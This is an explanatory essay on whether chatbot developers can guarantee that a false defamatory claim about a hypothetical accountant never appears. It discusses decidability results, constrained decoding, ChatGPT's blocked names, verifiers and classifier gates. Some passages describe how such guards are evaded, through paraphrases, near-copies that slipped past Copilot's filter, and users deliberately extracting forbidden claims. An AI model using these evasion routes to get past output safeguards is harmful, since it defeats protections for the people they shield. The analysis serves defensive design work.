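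Real products limit the length of their answers, so the set of possible answers is finite. Any finite set is decidable in principle by an algorithm that looks up each string in a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 300 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of the full length. Nobody could build a table that large, but the theorem is only about whether an exact guard exists. Amer and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to bounded outputs. They add that if the full set is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit. This does not show that an exact guard for a particular limit would be hard to find or take a lot of computation to run.

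It is also uncertain which strings within the length limit a given product can emit once its sampling routine discards unlikely tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost any output has some input that produces it. They got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that could not have been in its training data. But their proof assumes direct control over the numbers that represent the input inside the network. They say that it does not directly cover ordinary text prompts, and that an input may exist without being practical to find. This matters little for Venn, because the target claim is a short, ordinary sentence that the chatbot has already produced.

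#### Is the set undecidable?

The more important premise is that no algorithm can decide whether a text belongs to the forbidden set. Nobody has shown this for a claim about one person, as a reasonable reader would understand it. Everyone involved knows that Venn was not convicted, so her guard only has to detect whether a text asserts that she was. The undecidability of arithmetic is no precedent, because it concerns whether statements are true.

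A proof of undecidability might turn any program into a text that asserts Venn's conviction exactly when the program finishes. Formal logic has a similar result if "implies" means strict logical consequence. *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language* (Pratt-Hartmann, 2015) studies how hard it is to determine what follows from sentences in restricted forms of English. An algorithm can easily handle sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper". According to a review of *More fragments of language*, the problem gets harder with relative clauses, harder still with verbs such as "admires", and becomes undecidable if pronouns can also refer freely to people mentioned earlier.

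In strict logic, a contradictory text implies everything. A passage about artists and beekeepers with a hidden contradiction would therefore imply that Orla Venn was convicted, even if it never mentioned her. If outputs could be arbitrarily long, no algorithm could correctly determine for every text whether it contains a contradiction, so the set of texts that strictly imply her conviction would be undecidable.

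But Venn has no reason to want that set. None of her clients would think worse of her after reading a confused passage about beekeepers. An entailment check relies on normal reading and is meant to exclude such cases. A normal reader also stops after a few minutes. Amer and colleagues point out that it is decidable whether a program performs some action within a fixed number of steps, because one can run it for that long. If a computer could simulate a reasonable reader, the same approach would settle whether that reader, in the time available, would conclude from a text that Venn was convicted.

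Even when a set is undecidable, few of the cases that arise in practice may be difficult. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, observe that the worst cases of a logical problem can be much harder than randomly generated ones. In one standard problem, the hard cases cluster where there are about 4.17 conditions for each variable, and most others are easy. A language model's answers about an accountant's career are unlikely to resemble the worst cases.

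#### How often would the guard be wrong?

If both premises did hold, every guard would be wrong about infinitely many strings, but Venn still would not know how often users would see a mistake. The mistakes might all concern answers millions of words long, which the product would almost never give.

The same gap appears in arguments that language models must always invent some answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a proof that every model errs on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that the total probability of those errors can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and suitable algorithms. Amer and colleagues agree that their theorem sets no minimum for a guard's average error.

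A low average is less reassuring if some users are trying to obtain the claim. If these users account for a share α of all uses and succeed with probability σ, then at least α · σ of all uses end in a forbidden answer. Suppose that one question about Venn in a thousand comes from someone trying to obtain the claim, and that half of these attempts succeed. Then at least one question in 2,000 will produce it, even if ordinary users never see it. This calculation also applies to decidable sets. The result depends on how well the actual guard works, which no theorem about decidability can determine.

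### Writing the forbidden set down

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has written down exactly which strings are forbidden. The theorem assumes that every string is either forbidden or allowed, and Amer and colleagues note that this is true of a policy only once someone specifies it. "Whatever a reasonable reader would take to mean that Venn was convicted" does not settle every case. The trial judge and the UK Supreme Court, for example, interpreted the same Facebook post about strangling differently. If two careful lawyers sorted 10,000 answers about Venn, they would probably disagree about some, and a guard could not match both lists.

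The developer can remove the uncertainty by choosing a precise definition. A list of fixed wordings is precise, but it lets through "A jury found the accountant Orla Venn guilty of stealing her employer's money." The developer could also name a program and define the forbidden set as whatever that program flags. That program would then be an exact guard. But the developer could keep this promise however many accusations the program missed, so it would be worth little to Venn.

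A better response is to block doubtful cases along with clear ones. A guard can be sound under every reasonable interpretation of the promise if it blocks every sentence that would break the promise under at least one of them. The developer doesn't have to settle whether "Venn appeared in court over the embezzlement and left her firm soon afterwards" insinuates guilt if it is willing to lose that sentence. This causes more false blocks, and somebody still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable. Without that limit, the guard would eventually have to block even harmless sentences such as "Orla Venn is an accountant."

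Vagueness is therefore a more serious obstacle than undecidability, but not the only one. Although everyone would agree that the sentence about the jury belongs in the set, the developer still needs a program that recognises it and every other clear restatement, in any language and after any conversation. No known theorem rules out such a program for Venn, but that is no evidence that the developer's own guard is such a program.

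### Meaning that the recipient supplies

So far, the forbidden set has depended on what an ordinary reader would understand. Glukhov and colleagues consider a much broader rule, which forbids a text if its particular recipient can recover a forbidden meaning from it. A guard usually has no information about what the recipient knows, and any harmless-looking text might carry a forbidden meaning for somebody, so the guard cannot safely pass anything. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the only consistent policies are to permit every output or to permit none.

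Unlike the theorem about decidability, this result holds for outputs of limited length. The two results are compatible because Amer and colleagues take the forbidden set as fixed, while Glukhov and colleagues let it vary with what the recipient can recover. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can reliably produce text whose meaning the recipient will recover, and they acknowledge that existing models may not always do so. They also argue from undecidability, but concede that this argument does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

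The broader rule makes more sense for dangerous instructions than for defamation. Someone who recovers instructions from an innocent-looking text may learn how to do something harmful. But anyone who deliberately recovers "Orla Venn was convicted" had probably thought of it already, and an ordinary reader of the same text would learn nothing about her. A promise based on what a reasonable reader would understand can therefore allow such outputs. If the recipient then publishes the accusation in plain words, the recipient has made it readable to Venn's clients.

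Glukhov and colleagues also point out that people can combine several permitted outputs into something forbidden. Venn is more exposed to this problem because a user can do it by accident. In one conversation, the chatbot might truthfully say that Venn was the accountant who appeared at the trial. In another, it might say that an accountant in the trial went to prison, which is true if the defendant was also an accountant. A user who remembers both answers could conclude that Venn was convicted. A guard that reads the whole conversation can catch such a combination within it, but not one that a user assembles from separate conversations or other websites.

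Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a developer could limit a model to outputs approved in advance, though this would make it much less useful. Even this would not always prevent people from combining permitted answers to infer what the developer meant to withhold. The developer can promise that no single answer, read in its conversation, will assert the conviction, but not that nobody will ever infer it from several true answers.

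### Guards weaker than the model

An exact filter may exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for filters that inspect either the user's prompt or the model's answer. Developers usually want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues ask why developers wouldn't use the filter in place of the model if it needed as much computing power.

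Ball and colleagues prove that, for some possible models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography that some computations have no significant shortcut. A model with enough time can therefore respond to something in the prompt that a faster filter cannot detect. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, so the result does not show that any current chatbot has this weakness.

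Ball and colleagues' result about answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for some filters that run for longer than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm is difficult to judge from the text, such as a complex business plan with hidden consequences. They say that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter for them is trivial to build.

Venn's case is mostly the easier kind. A person who reads an answer and the conversation before it can usually tell whether the answer says she was convicted, without predicting the answer's effects. Borderline cases are difficult because readers disagree about them, and more computing power would not resolve that disagreement.

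For a promise to Venn, then, a guard that reads answers has a clear advantage over one that reads only questions. An innocent question such as "Who is Orla Venn?" can receive a false answer, and the product can respond to a loaded question such as "Why did Orla Venn go to prison?" with a correction. The guard also doesn't have to be weaker than the chatbot. Because few conversations concern Venn, the developer could afford to check the answers in them with an equally capable model, but would still need a reliable way to find those conversations.

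## Blocking words and names during generation

The simplest rule a developer could enforce for Orla Venn is a ban on words, such as the string "Venn was convicted". Constrained generation could enforce this ban by restricting which tokens a model may choose. Developers mostly use it to make models write code or structured data for other software to read, where one misplaced bracket can cause an error. Koo, Liu and He (2024) describe the general method in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. Before the model chooses each token, software determines which tokens the rule allows next and excludes the rest. The software then records the model's choice and repeats the process for the next token.

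### From a ban to an automaton

The software must track how close the text is to breaking the rule. It does this with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to each character it reads. For a ban on one string, the state only needs to record how many of the string's opening characters the text currently ends with.

"Venn was convicted" has 18 characters, including spaces, so the count of matched characters runs from 0 to 18. A capital V moves the count to 1, an "e" right after it moves the count to 2, and so on. Any character that doesn't match the next one in the phrase resets the count to 0, or to 1 if it is a capital V. The text breaks the rule if the count reaches 18.

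A model chooses tokens rather than characters, so the software runs every candidate token through the automaton one character at a time. Suppose the text so far is "In 2019 the accountant Orla Venn was", which puts the count at 8. Many tokens include the space before a word, as these do:

| Text ends in | Count | Candidate token | New count | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Venn was" | 8 | " appointed" | 0 | Yes |
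| "Venn was" | 8 | " convicted" | 18 | No |
| "Venn was" | 8 | " conv" | 13 | Yes |
| "Venn was conv" | 13 | "ersing" | 0 | Yes |
| "Venn was conv" | 13 | "icted" | 18 | No |

The software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity. The probability formula then gives that token exactly zero, because exp(−∞) = 0. The probabilities of the remaining tokens rise proportionally so that they still add up to 100%. In the earlier three-word example, removing "convicted" raises "appointed" from 60% to about 67% and "called" from 30% to about 33%.

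### One string, many tokenizations

The table also shows why a developer can't block a phrase by banning one sequence of tokens. A model might write the string as "Venn", " was" and " convicted", or it might split the last word into " conv" and "icted". A ban on the first sequence would not stop the second, although users would see the same text. An 18-character string has 17 gaps between characters, and any of them could be a token boundary, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 ways to split the string. A real vocabulary allows only some of these, but still too many to list by hand for every banned phrase.

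Koo and colleagues solve this by building a second automaton that maps every token in the vocabulary to its characters. Combining it with the first produces a single automaton that reads tokens but enforces the rule on the text they spell, however the model splits it. The second automaton needs to be built only once for each model, and the first, which contains the rule, works with any model. They report that their system prepares rules about 7,000 times faster than an earlier one.

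They also prove that any sequence of tokens the combined automaton accepts spells a text that obeys the rule. The string "Venn was convicted" therefore has zero probability in any answer, whatever the prompt or temperature. The proof does not depend on what the model has learned, so even prompts written to obtain the string cannot succeed. The developer can keep the strictest of the three promises for this string, at least in products where it controls the sampling.

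### What the ban misses

Blocking a string guarantees only that the model won't output that string, but Venn is concerned about the claim, which can be worded in other ways. Below are the ten outputs from the earlier table, under a ban on "Venn was convicted" and under a ban on her full name.

| | Output | Asserts the claim? | Ban on "Venn was convicted" | Ban on "Orla Venn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
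| 1 | The plain statement | Yes | Stops it | Stops it |
| 2 | The jury's verdict | Yes | Misses it | Stops it |
| 3 | "Yes" | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| 4 | No appeal against her conviction | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| 5 | The blog post, unchallenged | Yes | Stops it | Misses it |
| 6 | The blog post, corrected | No | Stops it wrongly | Lets it through |
| 7 | Venn's denial | No | Lets it through | Lets it through |
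| 8 | "The accountant in the trial" | If the reader can tell who it is | Misses it | Misses it |
| 9 | The crime story | Usually not | Usually lets it through | Stops it, usually wrongly |
| 10 | The trial and her departure | Probably not | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The phrase ban stops only two of the five outputs that clearly assert the claim. It also stops output 6, in which the chatbot tells the user that the blog post was wrong. The name ban does no better on this list, because several outputs use only her surname. Banning "Venn" alone would stop those, but the chatbot could no longer explain a Venn diagram.

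A developer could also use an automaton to enforce a broader rule, such as one that forbids any sentence containing both "Venn" and a word beginning with "convict", "guilty", "embezzl" or "prison". This would be an improvement because it blocks outputs 1, 2, 4 and 5. But it also blocks outputs 6, 7 and 10, along with "Orla Venn testified as a witness at an embezzlement trial", the sentence that best clears her name. And it still misses "Yes", "the accountant in the trial" and any wording that nobody thought to add.

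Blocking a token does not stop the model from finishing the sentence. If the software rules out " convicted" after "Orla Venn was", the model continues, and "found guilty" may be the next most likely wording. A filter that checked the completed answer for "convicted" could have withheld the whole answer. Blocking the token during generation can therefore turn an accusation that a simple program would detect into one that it would miss.

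### A perfect filter that let near-copies through

Researchers have measured something similar with memorised text, the passages from training data that language models sometimes reproduce. A developer might want to prevent this for privacy or copyright reasons. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checked each proposed token and removed it if it would complete a ten-token run that appeared at least ten times in the training text. To save space, they stored these runs in a Bloom filter, a compact form of list that never misses an entry but occasionally flags something that isn't on it.

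They tested the filter on four sizes of GPT-Neo, an openly available model with public training data. Each model received 50 tokens of a training passage and wrote the next 50. The filter worked as designed and made the continuations much less similar to the originals on average, but some remained close. In these cases, the model changed perhaps one token after every run of ten and then went on copying. A person would have called the result a copy, even though it contained no listed run.

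Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a commercial product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Copilot sometimes produced code that differed from the original only in its capital letters, its spacing or a few small errors. This happened even with ordinary prompts, and people who deliberately tried to get past the filter often succeeded.

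These results date from 2022 and concern older models. The rates also don't carry over to Venn, because a model that has memorised a long passage tends to return to it after a forced change of word, whereas a model guessing about an obscure accountant may go on to say something harmless. Her problem is harder in another respect, because a model can assert the claim without using any of its wording. Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies by how much wording they shared with the original, and that measure would miss a "Yes" in answer to "Was Orla Venn convicted of embezzlement?"

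Two years later, the system from Koo and colleagues could enforce rules as complex as the grammar of most programming languages. But these rules still concern only the form of the text. A grammar can require every bracket to close, and it can include any list of phrases, but it covers other versions of a phrase only if somebody has written them into it. Ippolito and colleagues expected that anticipating every variation would get harder as models became more capable.

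### Answers from templates

Developers can instead list what the product may say and block everything else. In a template-only product, the model only chooses a template, and ordinary software fills the gaps from a database that people have checked. One template might be "[Name] is [profession] in [town]", and another "[Name] gave evidence as [role] at [trial]". An automaton that accepts only completed templates gives every other text zero probability.

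The guarantee is much more useful than the one from a ban. Venn's record contains one profession, one town and one role in the trial, so each template produces a single sentence about her. Her lawyer could read everything the product can say about her in a minute or two, and people can judge the meaning of each sentence before any user sees it. The paraphrases, hints and one-word confirmations that get past a list of banned phrases cannot appear, because nobody has approved them.

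Koo and colleagues describe a looser version of this rule, in which the model must copy some continuous stretch of a reference text, and suggest it as a way to reduce invented answers. This version would not be safe for Venn. Suppose the reference says, accurately, "A blog post falsely reported that Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement." The model could copy only the last six words, which are the target claim. A rule that allows only whole sentences is better, but the model could still take "She was convicted of embezzlement," a true sentence about the defendant, and place it directly after a sentence about Venn. The developer therefore has to approve complete answers rather than individual sentences.

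Templates also move the risk of false claims from the model to the database. If a clerk attaches the florist's conviction to the accountant's record, the product will repeat the error in approved wording every time it uses that record. But people can find and correct a wrong database entry much more easily than a false association inside a model.

The developer loses open conversation. A user who asks what Venn said in her evidence, or wants help with a letter to her, gets nothing unless someone has written a template for it. That may be acceptable in a directory of accountants, but it would be unacceptable in a general chatbot, whose users expect to ask about anything.

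A general chatbot could use templates only for people who have complained. If it used them only when a user asked about Venn, the model might still name her in response to a question such as "Which accountants have been convicted of embezzlement?" The developer could address this by banning "Orla Venn" everywhere except inside an approved template. Somebody would then have checked every answer that contained her full name. The guarantee would not cover answers that identify her in some other way, such as output 8.

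### The Hood complaint

The best-known word ban in a chatbot is much cruder than any of these designs. It seems to have begun with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had been chief financial officer of a central bank subsidiary that printed banknotes, and he discovered and reported that it was bribing foreign officials. According to TL News, ChatGPT instead generated claims that he was accused of bribing officials in three countries, had pleaded guilty to two counts of false accounting, and had received 30 months in prison for them. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported that Hood learned of the claims from members of the public. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal complaint on 21 March 2023.

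Accounts differ on what followed. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) says that OpenAI resolved the matter in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements before Hood's deadline. Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that OpenAI at first ignored the letter and then, after several reminders, sent an aggressive reply that relied on a small disclaimer about accuracy. He said the company later corrected the description of his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error when users asked about his past. He dropped the case because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the changes had reduced the damages he could expect. He describes no agreement, and he is the better source on whether there was one.

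Hood also recalled that ChatGPT's answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some entirely correct, with the invented prison sentence in the middle. Unlike a filter for his name, a filter for false statements would have had to distinguish them from the true ones.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

These blocks became widely known in late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. By early December, users had found that the names of Hood, the financial journalist David Faber and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, were also blocked. Asking for the response again produced the same error, according to Entrepreneur.

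Ars Technica found that the names had no effect in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on the same models. The block was therefore part of the consumer product and left the model unchanged. Unlike the token-by-token method above, it ended the response entirely. If software had only ruled out the tokens that spell "Brian Hood", the model could have gone on to describe the mayor of his town.

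OpenAI confirmed only part of this at the time. It said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it removed that block. In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted in Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI’s ChatGPT crash at the name “David Mayer”?*, it added that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It did not give details of the tool or explain the other five names.

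Ars Technica, which had noticed the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, inferred that the other names had probably been added to the list after complaints about false answers. That fits Turley, who had written in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. But he told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Zittrain had made no known complaint. Scorza had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted, which suggests that his name was added for a different reason. ChatGPT responded normally when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI over a false answer.

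Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was speculating like everyone else. Ars Technica's reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that OpenAI read all of his articles and had not disputed them. A company's silence is weak evidence that a report is accurate, especially when the company is declining to explain itself to anyone.

### Blocklists in 2026

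Canada's federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones published better evidence on 6 May 2026, in the results of a joint investigation. OpenAI told them that it keeps a "blocklist", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). If someone reports false information that OpenAI can't correct for technical reasons, the company said, it adds that person's verified details to the list so that ChatGPT's answers no longer include them. It does the same for people who ask it to delete their data. This supports the general explanation that Ars Technica gave in 2024, but it doesn't establish how any particular name got onto the list.

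Blocking therefore continues, but it is unclear whether the five original names still stop the chatbot. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that accuses OpenAI of censorship, asked ChatGPT about Turley in April 2025 and repeatedly received the old error message. OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can now block specific details about a public figure without blocking everything about them. This would suit Venn far better than a ban on her name, if OpenAI offered it to private individuals too. But if the software recognises a detail by looking for particular words, it will miss paraphrases, as any other word list does.

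Venn would first have to get onto the list. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks applicants for proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and precise reasons. The company weighs each request against the public interest, including whether the information helps users assess someone's professional services. A real embezzlement conviction would help people choose an accountant, so Venn's request depends on showing that the claim about her is false. OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts but will give weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. A court record that lists her as a witness would be good evidence.

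Her name could be a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI acts only when it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that this may often be impossible, for example when someone has a common name. The regulators identified this as a gap in the correction process. Having a second Orla Venn makes a false answer about the accountant more likely, and may also prevent her from getting a block.

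### Who pays for a blocked name

If OpenAI blocked "Orla Venn", the product could no longer name the florist either, although she had not asked for the block. The David Mayer error affected a name that hundreds or thousands of people may have. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks for help sorting a class list and is refused because one pupil has a blocked name. Techdirt mentions a theatre historian called David Mayer whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant using the same name. Nobody has shown that he was the reason for the block, but if he was, a measure meant to stop him being confused with the militant also affected everyone else called David Mayer.

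Blocking a name suppresses true statements about the person along with false ones. A chatbot that can't mention Hood, for example, can't explain who exposed the banknote bribery. Ars Technica expected that ChatGPT would also be unable to answer questions about its article on the blocked names, because the article contained them. Outsiders could also use the names to interfere with other people's use of the product. One engineer demonstrated that he could make a session stop without the user understanding why.

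Blocking a name has both benefits and drawbacks for the person who complained. A client who asks about Venn by name will no longer read that she is a convicted embezzler, and Venn might reasonably accept almost any drawback for that. But the client also won't learn that she is an accountant or that she was only a witness, and may wonder why a chatbot that discusses everyone else stops responding at her name. The block also does not protect her from answers that describe her without naming her, or from other companies' products if it covers only the consumer app, as it did in 2024.

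Techdirt raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that hard-coded blocks are an easy way to quiet people who threaten to sue, that the method won't scale, and that responsibility should fall on users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. The point about scale is fair for full-name blocks, because each new block removes a name, and everyone who shares it, from the product. Holding users responsible does little for Venn, because a client who reads the false answer and hires a different accountant has published nothing, and Venn may never find out why the client didn't call.

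## Checking the meaning of outputs with verifiers and classifiers

Word lists miss most restatements of the claim about Orla Venn and block true sentences that use the same words. A better guard has to check what an answer means, and developers have two main tools for this. A verifier splits an answer into individual claims and tests whether any of them implies the target claim. A classifier gate is a trained model that scores prompts or outputs and blocks those above a threshold. Both can catch wordings nobody anticipated. But neither comes with a proof like the one for a banned string, so their value to Venn depends on how often they are wrong.

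### Testing an answer claim by claim

Suppose a user asks what happened to Orla Venn, and the model writes: "Orla Venn is an accountant who gave evidence at an embezzlement trial. She did not appeal against her conviction. A florist of the same name has a conviction for embezzlement." Before the user sees this, the verifier splits it into single claims, identifies the person each one is about, and checks whether it entails the target claim.

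| Claim after splitting | Person | Implies the target claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Orla Venn is an accountant. | The accountant | No |
| Orla Venn gave evidence at an embezzlement trial. | The accountant | No |
| Orla Venn did not appeal against her embezzlement conviction. | The accountant | Yes |
| Orla Venn, a florist, has a conviction for embezzlement. | The florist | No |

One positive result is enough for the product to block or rewrite the answer.

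A language model usually splits the output into claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to divide a sentence wherever the evidence could support one part but not the other, and to keep names, dates and negations intact. Each claim must also be understandable without the surrounding text and keep the meaning it had there, which is the test in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). A splitter that follows this rule can turn the reply "Yes" into "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement" if it also receives the user's question.

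Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. A splitter might extract "Venn was convicted" from "A blog post falsely reported that Venn was convicted", and the verifier would then block a correction. It might also separate two claims that imply the conviction only when combined, such as "Venn was the only accountant at the trial" and "The accountant at the trial went to prison". The verifier should therefore test the whole answer as well as its parts.

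It can be hard to tell whom a claim is about because one name can refer to several people and one person can go by several names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) calls these problems ambiguity and variability. Both affect claims about Orla Venn. The splitter in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) replaces a partial name with the full one whenever the context supplies it. This works well for a biography, which has one known subject, but expanding "Venn" to "Orla Venn" doesn't show which Orla Venn an answer means. The verifier therefore also needs a short record of each woman's profession, town and connection to a trial.

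The entailment check then compares two texts and typically returns one of three labels: supported, contradicted or not enough information. Developers mostly use such checks to test whether sources support an answer. Here the check tests whether the answer supports a fixed claim, that Orla Venn the accountant was convicted of embezzlement. If the label is "supported", the answer belongs in the forbidden set.

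If it does, the product can withhold the answer, delete the offending sentence or ask the model to try again. Deleting the sentence may not fully remove the claim, because a later sentence such as "She has since been released" still implies the conviction. A second attempt needs the same checks as the first. It is safer to substitute a prewritten statement about Venn that her lawyer has approved.

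### Gates on prompts, finished answers and streaming text

A classifier gate skips the intermediate steps and gives the text a single score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic trained gates to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at the company wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that permit, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They used Anthropic's model Claude to generate many permitted and forbidden prompts and answers, translated them into other languages and trained the gates on the results. A developer could write similar rules for Venn. The forbidden examples would include accusations against her in many different forms, and the permitted ones would include corrections, denials and true statements about the florist.

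A gate on prompts takes little compute because it runs before the model has written anything. It can't replace a guard on answers, but it can send every conversation that seems to be about Venn to a slower, more careful check.

A gate that checks only finished answers can use the full text. But chatbots normally display answers as they write them, so such a gate must either delay the whole answer or retract sentences the user has already read. Some gates therefore check the answer while the model is writing it. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as the model produces it. In *SentGuard* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgment. Their gate holds back one sentence at a time and checks it while the model writes the next. On five safety benchmarks, it caught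 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

Checking sentence by sentence works well for Venn because the accusation usually fits into one sentence, which the user never sees if the gate catches it. But the gate would also block a correction such as "A blog post says that Venn was convicted of embezzlement. The post is wrong," because the first sentence alone belongs in the forbidden set and the gate would stop the answer before the second. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a gate that instead forecasts whether the rest of the answer is likely to be harmful. Such a gate might let the correction through, but it might also cut off a truthful account of the trial, because stories about accountants and embezzlement trials so often end in a conviction.

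Every gate needs a threshold score above which it blocks an answer. Suppose a gate gives the plain accusation a score of 0.97, the unchallenged blog post 0.70, the corrected blog post 0.60 and the sentence about her testimony 0.20. A threshold of 0.65 sorts all four correctly. But if the model produces an unusual paraphrase of the accusation that scores 0.50, the developer can catch it only by lowering the threshold, which also blocks the corrected blog post. As long as some forbidden answer scores below some permitted one, every threshold will miss a forbidden answer or block a permitted one.

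In practice, developers often set a limit on false blocks and accept whatever misses result. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of Anthropic's newer gates to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This is a sensible way to keep a weapons filter from blocking ordinary users, but it would be a poor way to tune a guard for Venn. Hardly any of those conversations mention an accountant's embezzlement trial, so the guard could block every true answer about her while barely affecting the figure.

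### Accuracy on fact-checking tests

The largest standard test of entailment checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a statement. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran their system on all 29,320 test items in November 2026. The system, which their company sells, combines the verdicts of three commercial models. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The best single model on the public leaderboard had practically the same score.

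Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates that matter to Venn in different ways. The system recognised 81.9% of the supported statements and 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Suppose the document is an answer about Venn and the statement is that she was convicted. At these rates, the system would miss 18.1% of the answers that accuse her and wrongly block 22.8% of those that don't. One of the three models, used alone, recognised 89.1% of the supported statements and 66.6% of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy was less than two points lower, but as a guard it would miss only 10.9% of the accusations and block 33.4% of the harmless answers.

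Some of these errors come from the test itself. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabeled. After they removed the ambiguous items and corrected the labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100. This probably overstates the gain somewhat, because they looked for errors only where models had disagreed with the human labels. One cause of ambiguity they identify is a document that gives only part of a person's name while the statement gives all of it, and the same doubt will arise with real answers about "Venn".

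Results on biographies are closer to Venn's case. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several checkers on roughly 3,000 human-labelled claims about 100 subjects. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, was right on 84.3% of them, and MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, was right on 83.1%. These scores may not hold for other material. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a larger version of MiniCheck scored 77.4% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark but only 50.0% on scientific claims, where it did no better than guessing. A developer would have to test any checker on answers about Venn before relying on it.

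Verifiers are particularly weak at judging near-misses. *When Verification Fails* (2026) finds that models tend to accept a claim once its most prominent part has support, even if another part fails. That study used clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, but the same error would be damaging here. A verifier could decide that "Venn's evidence helped to convict her manager of embezzlement" means Venn was convicted, because the sentence contains her name, a conviction and the right crime.

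Fact-checkers use a related task, claim matching, to find out whether they have already investigated a claim. Reported scores for this task are far higher, but the non-matches tested were easier to reject. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, tested language models on 1,000 pairs of tweets and fact-checked claims. The best model reached an F1 score, which combines misses and false matches, of 97.2%. The 500 non-matching pairs put a tweet next to a claim from a different fact-check, which is much easier to reject than a near-miss. Opposite claims also count as matches because the same evidence settles both, so "the sky is blue" matches "the sky is red". A matcher of this kind could help to find answers about Venn's supposed conviction, but it would treat the accusation and the denial alike.

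The wording of the instructions also affected the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 whether two texts "express the same meaning" gave an F1 score of 80.3% when the question ended with "Yes or no?" and 74.2% when it didn't. A developer that has tested a checker should therefore keep using the same instructions and model.

### Negation, other languages and namesakes

The best answers about Venn often contain a negation, such as "Venn was never convicted". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated the answer more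 often when they were more confident of it originally. These are odd questions, and answering them is a different task from checking an answer, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a verifier would misread a denial.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested whether models could identify which rules of a written policy a conversation had broken, and defamation was one of its ten subjects. A common error was to react to keywords without checking who had made a statement and whether the chatbot affirmed it. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own. A checker that made this error would block "A blog post reported that Venn was convicted, but she was only a witness."

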